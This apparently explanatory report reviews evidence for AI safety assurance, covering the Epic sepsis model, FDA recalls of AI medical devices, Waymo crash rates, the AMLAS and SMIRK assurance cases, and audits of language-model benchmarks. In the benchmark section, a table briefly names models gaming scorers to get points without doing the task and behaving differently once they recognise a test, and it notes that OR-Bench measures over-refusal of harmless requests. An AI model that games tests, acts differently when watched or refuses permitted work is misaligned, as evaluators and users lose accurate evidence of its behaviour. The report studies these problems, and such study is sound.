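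The model's inputs may have been part of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, mention that these included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model could raise its score after the doctor had recognised the danger. They also mention that Epic had compared the model's scores with labels that were not based on clinical criteria.

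Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, is trained on each hospital's own patients, whereas the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. It also uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic told the researchers in a meeting that the new version had reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

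Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis model prospectively on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they chose the threshold at which the model found 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that finds 60% of cases | Visits with sepsis | Flagged visits that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
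| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures predicted the AUC fairly well, but the AUC was a poor guide to what staff would experience. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet its alerts were less often right than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Thresholds also didn't carry over between sites. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have found fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

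The last column matters most for safety. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model found about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%.

The alerts can also influence the labels. Under the definition used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so a doubtful alert can end up being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

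The hospitals kept the first version running silently, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site. However, staff saw only the new version's alerts, so any influence the alerts had on the labels would have favoured that version. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

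The study was not designed to measure whether the alerts save lives, so this remains unknown. All four health systems had done local training, so the study does not cover hospitals that skip it. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Medical devices and recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-enabled medical devices through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients. The older device may have entered the market in the same way, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that gaps in the evidence can therefore spread through a whole chain of devices.

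In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices. They found that 126 had only retrospective evidence, meaning tests on data that already existed, and that 93 had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 505 had a reported clinical performance study, 218 had none, and the information was missing for 180. A reported study can also be hard to judge. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 13 of the recalled devices had a reported study, but details of the study's design were given for only four of them.

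If clinical tests before release find faults, clinically tested devices should have fewer recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices, 60 of which had at least one recall. After adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of the 182 recall events, 43% occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

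This association doesn't show that the missing tests caused the recalls. Manufacturers may test some kinds of devices less and also recall them more often for unrelated reasons. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of software-only devices. A pump or scanner can fail mechanically, and a clinical test of its algorithm would not prevent that. Lee and colleagues found that publicly listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and suggest that investors may push for fast launches. Listed companies might instead have more devices in use or monitor them more closely.

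Ren and colleagues tried to separate these influences. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, they estimated that a typical device's chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges overlap almost completely. Devices with missing information had an estimated recall risk 1.39 times as high as those with a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference in risk.

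The adjusted result may also understate the benefit of clinical tests. The statistical method shrinks weak effects towards zero, and the adjustment includes problems that users reported after release. If a lack of testing causes problems in use that lead to recalls, adjusting for those problems removes part of the effect of testing.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of failure, because a conscientious manufacturer may recall a device for a minor fault and a careless one may never notice a serious fault. The count is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices and Ren and colleagues worked with 43, although both used the FDA's list, with cut-off dates only three months apart. The evidence is a good reason to ask for clinical tests, but a regulator can't tell from it how many recalls those tests would prevent.

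### Waymo's crash record

Crashes measure harm more directly than recalls do, and Waymo's taxis have driven far enough for their crash rates to be informative. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, covers 56.7 million miles driven with no one behind the wheel. It reported 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%.

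On its website, Waymo applies the same methods to newer data, which covered 271.3 million miles in five US urban areas by June 2026. The table shows how many Waymo vehicles were in crashes and how many vehicles with human drivers would have been over the same distance, both calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals do not account for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
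|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The outcomes cover everyone involved in a crash, including cyclists and people in other cars, regardless of fault. Data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same areas. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways.

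The benchmark is also adjusted for where in a city the taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the matching benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A mistake in this adjustment could change the result considerably, and data from more miles would not correct it.

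### How far the comparison can be trusted

Waymo's choice of roads can't explain most of the difference, because its taxis go where customers want to travel and the benchmark uses the same parts of the same cities. But the reduction varies a lot between cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, while the human benchmark was 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reductions were 71% and 90%. In Los Angeles the reduction was only 65%. The reduction in a city getting its first driverless taxis may therefore differ from the overall 82%.

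The adjustment doesn't account for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Late-night driving is riskier, so the comparison could be biased for or against the taxis, depending on when they are busiest.

Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human benchmark using a government estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% with it. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, also shows a reduction of 82%.

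The serious-injury figures are more fragile because they depend on three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Six more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 84%.

Driverless taxis also carry one fewer person who could be hurt, and sometimes carry nobody. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell about as much as crashes that caused an injury.

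The benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a Waymo taxi could do better than the average driver without doing better than a sober one in a new car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern assistance systems. The second figure accounts for old cars but not for drunk drivers.

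Waymo's staff did much of this research, and the insurer Swiss Re worked with the company on the claims study. Peer reviewers have examined the methods, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations, but they still have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this dependence. It uses reports from every company that files them and compares only the mix of crash types. If one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share must fall too. In Waymo's own data, intersection crashes make up 39% of the human benchmark for injuries but 8% of Waymo's total. Front-to-rear crashes, which fell by only 48%, make up 17% of the benchmark and 48% of Waymo's total. This method can check the pattern of the results, but it can't show whether crashes became rarer overall.

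Deaths are still too rare to support a conclusion, and Waymo doesn't report them separately. Even with no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. Waymo instead cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The injury data make these results plausible, but data from real driving can confirm less about deaths than about other outcomes.

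### When field evidence expires

The 271.3 million miles include many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo argues that it is measuring the service's overall effect on safety, that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. It approves each new release through a separate process before using it to carry passengers. The overall result has been stable. The reduction in injury crashes was already 80% after 7.1 million miles.

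A long record can nevertheless make a bad update hard to detect. If the latest release doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles and had driven 10 million miles, the overall reduction would fall by less than one percentage point. Waymo would notice the problem much sooner by counting each release's crashes separately. At the old rate, it would expect 6.7 crashes in 10 million miles, with only a 2% chance of 13 or more, so it could investigate any release that reached 13 within that distance.

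This rule has a known false-alarm rate of 2%, but it would detect a doubled crash rate only 58% of the time. Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in early 2026, so even this weak check would take about three weeks. The same check would be useless for serious injuries, because Waymo would expect only about 0.1 serious-injury crashes in 10 million miles. Waymo has to look for earlier warning signs, such as hard braking or near misses, and show that these predict injuries.

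Evidence of performance can also stop applying when the software stays the same but the conditions of use change. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so neither its record nor the benchmark covers driving in a Minneapolis winter. Similarly, if a hospital's laboratory slowed down and fewer patients had a blood count within the first hour, more patients would develop sepsis before the Epic model could give a reliable score.

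A model's success can also distort the data. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops organ damage, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Retraining the model on such records would teach it not to flag similar patients. To avoid this, a hospital could withhold alerts for a small random group of patients, but doctors may consider that unethical once they believe the alerts work.

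An owner can decide in advance which changes should lead to new tests, such as a new version or sensor, a new city, a new group of patients or a change in how staff respond to alerts. Changes in the inputs can give a warning before anyone knows the outcomes, for instance if the share of missing blood counts rises from 10% to 30%. Separate limits for each situation, following the approach of Herd and colleagues, would keep an average dominated by clear days from hiding worse performance in fog. Each limit needs a known false-alarm rate, because an owner watching 50 measures, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, should expect one false alarm per round of checks.

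### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

If every update required a new approval, manufacturers would have a reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed. In December 2022 the US Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer for a description of the changes it intends to make, a protocol for each change, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. Each protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.

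For example, a company that sells software for detecting strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. Its protocol could require the updated version to find at least 92% of strokes in new scans from five hospitals, and to do no worse than the old version on the scanners already supported. If an update failed either test, the company would not release it. If the company wanted the software to detect tumours as well, it would have to apply again, because that would be a new intended use.

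Under a plan of this kind, the company commits to when it will test again, and the regulator can check that it does. The plan's value depends on the tests in the protocol. For example, the company would need fresh scans for each update to avoid the problems of a reused test set. The plan also doesn't cover changes in the conditions where the software is used. When a hospital begins to admit much older patients, nobody has modified the device, so the hospital or the manufacturer has to notice from the results that the original tests no longer apply.

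## Complete cases and surveys of practitioners

The carmaker still has to combine its proofs, test results, simulated drives and monitoring plans into an assurance case. A few researchers have published such cases in enough detail for outsiders to check.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) introduced AMLAS, a method the University of York designed for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component. The developer works through six stages while developing the component, and returns to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem.

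| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet, and in what environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translates these into performance and robustness requirements for a learned model |
| 3. Data | Sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, then collects separate sets for development, internal tests and verification |
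| 4. Learning | Trains the model and checks it on the internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Checks the model by tests or proof, using data that had no influence on training |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the system and checks that the system meets its own safety requirements |

At the end of each stage, the developer draws a piece of the argument as a tree. The top claim might be that a sign detector meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. The developer splits this claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each of them, and notes the assumptions and context on which each claim depends. AMLAS supplies templates for these trees, with blanks for the component's details.

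In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The developer first decides how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver. Dividing this number by the number of stop signs on 1,000 miles of road gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign many times as the car approaches, so the detector can miss it in some images without harm. In the example, the detector has to find the sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images.

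In the second stage, Paterson and colleagues replace these three requirements with one. The detector's mean average precision, a score that accounts for missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, must be at least 0.90 across 1,728 combinations of conditions. The conditions are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage.

The developer has to justify this replacement, but the example's justification contains a slip. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that a detector whose boxes are too poor to meet the precision requirement also fails the distance requirement. The developer needs to show the converse, that any detector meeting the precision requirement also places signs within 1.2 metres. Otherwise a detector could pass the test and still place a motorway exit's stop sign on the main carriageway.

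AMLAS is meant for models trained once on labelled data, such as image classifiers. Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with generative models such as language models.

### SMIRK, a braking system in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They published the code, the data and the complete case, with the 34 items AMLAS prescribes.

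SMIRK's developers kept its operational design domain very small so that they could finish the work. SMIRK works on single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. This second network, an autoencoder, learned to compress and reconstruct the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object, and SMIRK then doesn't brake. Borg and colleagues added this out-of-distribution check because braking hard for a traffic cone can also kill someone, and the driver has no chance to prevent it.

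Eight computer-generated figures each moved through the same 616 scenarios. The developers used three figures for training, two for internal tests and three for the final verification, so the figures in the final verification were new to the detector. Cones, cubes and other simple shapes represented everything other than pedestrians. Engineers from a project partner that had taken no part in training ran the verification.

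| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

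The first row understates the detector's performance, because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The detector alone found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one.

The paper concludes that SMIRK met every requirement. However, one written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while the test allowed 3%. SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test without meeting the written requirement. The paper doesn't explain why the two limits differ.

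### What the extra check cost

Without the out-of-distribution check, SMIRK would have had too many false detections. The check increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The miss rate was still below the 7% limit, but the published figures show that the extra misses were very unevenly distributed.

Borg and colleagues report results separately for men, women and children. The verification data contained only one man, a road worker. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, all of which occurred within 50 metres. Since all three figures moved through the same scenarios, he appears in roughly a third of the 92,592 images at that distance, or about 30,900. SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of these, so it would fail the 7% requirement on images of him alone. His work clothes may explain the misses, since the network was trained on three people in ordinary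 and office clothes.

Borg and colleagues examined one group closely, children, whom they called the most troublesome part of the data. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed children in 0.81% of images.

SMIRK's misses of the road worker could be worse in a moving car than the percentage suggests, because once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter. A single wrong rejection can therefore prevent SMIRK from braking at all.

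That did not happen in the tests of the whole system, where SMIRK started to brake every time. The developers chose 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, angle and figure, so that every pair of values occurred together at least once, and then repeated them with small random changes. But the road worker appears in only four of the 25. Even if those four and their repeats were a random sample, eight successes would only rule out a failure rate above 31%.

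The system requirement was also only that the car start to brake. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and was running towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h.

Borg and colleagues admit several other gaps:

- Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone puts it there, so the detector saw hardly any of the bushes, signs and animals that it might mistake for people.
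- All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and a more realistic one might have changed the results.
- The out-of-distribution check was too unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so the developers switched it off there.
- They had not systematically examined how the case would carry over to a real car.

The case shows that a small team can complete all the stages of AMLAS and publish the result. It is weaker evidence that the argument is right, because a reader can use simple arithmetic to find a requirement that was not met and a road worker who was not protected. Most companies publish nothing that would allow such a check.

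### From a permitted failure rate to a requirement on the model

SMIRK's developers adapted most of their numbers from earlier research. They took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that it was achievable, but that does not show it is safe enough. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, instead derives such a number from the failure rate that aviation rules allow.

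His example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A learned detector looks for the sign in camera images. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failed alert as minor, which allows up to one per 1,000 flight hours.

Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could prevent the alert, to divide this allowance among the parts of the system. Sign detection's share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights, a tenth of what the rule permits over an average flight of four hours. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai allows 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

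The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. If the camera can first make out the sign at 85 metres, the system has about 1.2 seconds to raise the alert, during which it processes 12 images. It confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them.

Let *p* be the probability of missing the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, the probability of no alert is

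*P* = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), added up for *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.124, *P* is almost exactly the permitted 0.0002. Pai sets the requirement at *p* ≤ 0.1, which gives a *P* of about 0.00005. A system that may fail once in 5,000 taxi operations can therefore use a detector that misses one image in ten.

He also calculates how many test images this takes. To show that the miss rate measured in a test lies within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ, the tester needs at least

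*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent images. Pai chooses ε = 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, which gives 26,393.

The weak point is the assumption that misses in successive images are independent, as it was with the video images of pedestrians. Glare that hides the sign in one image will usually hide it in the next. Suppose the detector misses 1% of signs in all of their images and the other signs in 9.1% of theirs. Its average miss rate is 10%, as required, but the system fails for at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

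Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent. He argues that engineers can assume independence when setting requirements but not when verifying them, and that they must test the component on realistic image sequences against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 failures in 10,000. Verifying that limit takes 14,978 independent approaches to a sign without a missed alert, by the zero-failure bound. The per-image figure is therefore a useful target for training the detector, but meeting it doesn't show that the system is safe.

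For now, Pai assumes that nothing else on the airfield looks like a "No Entry" sign, and he does not yet set limits for false alarms or for unusual images. He concedes that the current requirements are therefore too optimistic.

Pai's paper is also a rare example of one researcher reworking another's case. Dmitriev and colleagues had analysed the same system in 2024. Pai found that their fault tree treated a missing alert as if the whole alert function had stopped working, although an alert can fail to appear while everything is running. They had also used a less exact formula, which allowed the detector to miss 19% of images if five detections were enough to confirm a sign. By Pai's formula, a system with those values would fail about 4 times in 10,000, twice his limit.

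### Waiting for the first certificate

Pai's braking system is an illustration and SMIRK is a demonstrator, but Daedalean, which worked with EASA on the W-shaped process, has tried to get a real product approved. Its two joint studies with EASA examined what evidence an authority should ask for. The first, which EASA called a major step towards defining "learning assurance", applied the ideas to a neural network that uses a camera to guide a pilot's landing. The second used a system that detects other aircraft, according to Aviation Week.

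Daedalean then applied for approval of the traffic detector in December 2021. In an early roadmap, the company expected certificates for traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023, and for a version that could land the aircraft by itself in an emergency in 2024. These dates slipped, and Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that the company expected approval of PilotEye, the traffic detector for aeroplanes, by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. By June 2025, the US and European authorities had completed two of four audits and the expected date had moved to the end of that year, according to AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025).

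PilotEye, Daedalean's traffic detector, was still going through certification in October 2025. AOPA, a US pilots' association, quoted a prediction that it would probably be the first safety-critical product in civil aviation based on machine learning, which implies that no such product had a certificate yet.

Authorities have reason to be slow with the first product of its kind, so the delay doesn't show that the method is unworkable. But EASA's process has influenced standards for years without its most important test, whether an applicant can satisfy it and then fly safely. PilotEye will also be a fairly easy test, because it supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment and only alerts the pilot.

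### What practitioners report

Published cases reveal little about ordinary practice in companies, partly because companies fear liability. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest responsibility for SMIRK. Legal discussions can stall such projects completely. The researchers removed most of the record of who had contributed what, and accept that this weakens their work.

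Surveys can reach people who would never publish a case. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed practitioners about their processes, the standards they follow, how they verify and validate their systems, and the bugs they meet. Of the 129 people who started the survey, 110 had relevant experience. However, experience with model-based software engineering counted as relevant, so some who answered the verification questions may never have worked on an autonomous system.

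*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveys practitioners about monitoring after release. Its 16 multiple-choice questions measure how common various monitoring practices are, and nine open questions let respondents describe their experience. The researchers found some respondents by searching LinkedIn. In the second of two rounds, they added four questions to check respondents' attention and experience.

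Such surveys are better at revealing problems than at measuring how common they are. If half of 110 randomly chosen practitioners used a certain test method, the 95% margin of error would be about ±9 percentage points. But the respondents volunteered, and people who monitor their systems carefully may be more willing to answer questions about monitoring. Respondents also reported what they believe they do, and nobody has checked their answers against their records.

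The SMIRK project team spent substantial time agreeing on what counts as a false detection. If the detector finds a child but draws the box too small, the usual scoring rule counts this as a false detection, even though braking would be correct. A manager who takes "false detections" to mean "braking for nothing" would therefore misjudge the system. The team also struggled to find anyone willing to store its 185 gigabytes of images after the funding ended, and without the images no one could repeat the tests.

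### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because the developer starts with the claim that the system is safe and then collects support for it, usually with a release date approaching. The AMLAS diagrams have standard symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and justifications, but none for a reason why a claim might be false. To keep the diagrams clear, Paterson and colleagues also leave out the arguments for trusting each supporting document.

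A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that any method of approval relies on someone's judgement, and that a written argument at least lets others see where it is weak. They recommend having people outside the project attack the case, and recording counter-arguments, sometimes called defeaters, which the developer must answer with evidence. AMLAS meets a small part of this recommendation by requiring a log of the model's errors. SMIRK's log covers distant children and half-visible pedestrians, but not the road worker.

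Independence doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will challenge a safety case. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser who failed to examine it properly. The engineers who verified SMIRK had not trained its detector, but their task was to check a list of requirements. Someone told to find a pedestrian whom SMIRK would fail to protect might have started with the out-of-distribution check and worked out from the project's own results which people it was most likely to reject.

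It is not yet known how many flaws such a challenger would generally find. Researchers could study this the same way they study test methods, by planting known flaws in several assurance cases, such as a loosened threshold or an average that hides poor results for one subgroup. They could then give the cases to reviewers, instruct only some of them to write counter-arguments, and count how many flaws each set of reviewers finds.

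## Audits of whether benchmarks measure what they claim

An assurance case for a general-purpose language model must rely on benchmarks for much of its evidence. Developers also use benchmark scores to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that such results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. If a model does well on tests of hacking or biology, its developer may make the public version refuse certain requests, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

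A score that is too low can be as dangerous as one that is too high. Suppose a developer plans to restrict any model that scores 75% or higher on a hacking test, but 30% of the tasks reject every correct solution. No model can score above 70%, so the restriction will never apply, however skilled the model is.

A benchmark score can mislead in several ways.

| Problem | What happens | Effect on the score |
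|---|---|---|
| Wrong construct | The tasks measure something other than the property in the benchmark's name | Too high or too low |
| Faulty items | A question is unclear, or its answer key or test is wrong | Usually too low, but too high if a test checks too little |
| Contamination | The model saw the tasks or their solutions in training | Too high |
| Gaming the scorer | The model gets the points without doing the task | Too high, unless someone notices |
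| Recognition of the test | The model behaves differently from the way it behaves in use | Too high or too low |

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the designers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

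The coding scheme divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and the claims its designers make. For the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the answer key exactly. One expert coded each paper, and a second converted the responses into standard categories.

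| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

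Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Two designers can define such a concept differently and so measure different things. Few papers gave the kind of error bars that NIST's AI 800-3 recommends.

These percentages are approximate because coding a paper requires judgement. Two experts independently coded 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

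Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Reused exam questions, for example, may not be representative tasks. An exam without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

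GSM8K has been judged a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised its scores. A claim about logical reasoning in general would need more support, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Benchmarks with the same name

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even when the paper describing it is well argued. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how the benchmarks ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, their rankings should be similar, and should resemble each other more than they resemble rankings from reasoning tests.

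They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Every difference is 1 place, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

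Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked models fairly consistently. For safety properties such as bias and refusal of harmful requests, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. A developer who reports one bias score therefore tells readers little about how the model would do on another bias test. The low correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are badly made, because a property such as bias may have several parts that vary independently.

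Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, can reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, and the average correlations differed by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for recent commercial releases, so a developer could appear to have reduced its model's bias by improving the model's reasoning.

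Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used a language model to grade the answers ranked models similarly. Once Desai and colleagues accounted for the scoring method, two benchmarks that shared a concept were no more alike than two that didn't.

The same comparison can also support a benchmark. OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and its model rankings matched rankings from other tests of this kind much better than rankings on any capability tested. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as the tests' designers had expected.

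### Broken tasks

Comparing benchmarks reveals little about their individual tasks, which someone has to inspect. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, a model receives a description of a problem in a real open-source program and changes the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change is correct. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 tasks before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

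OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

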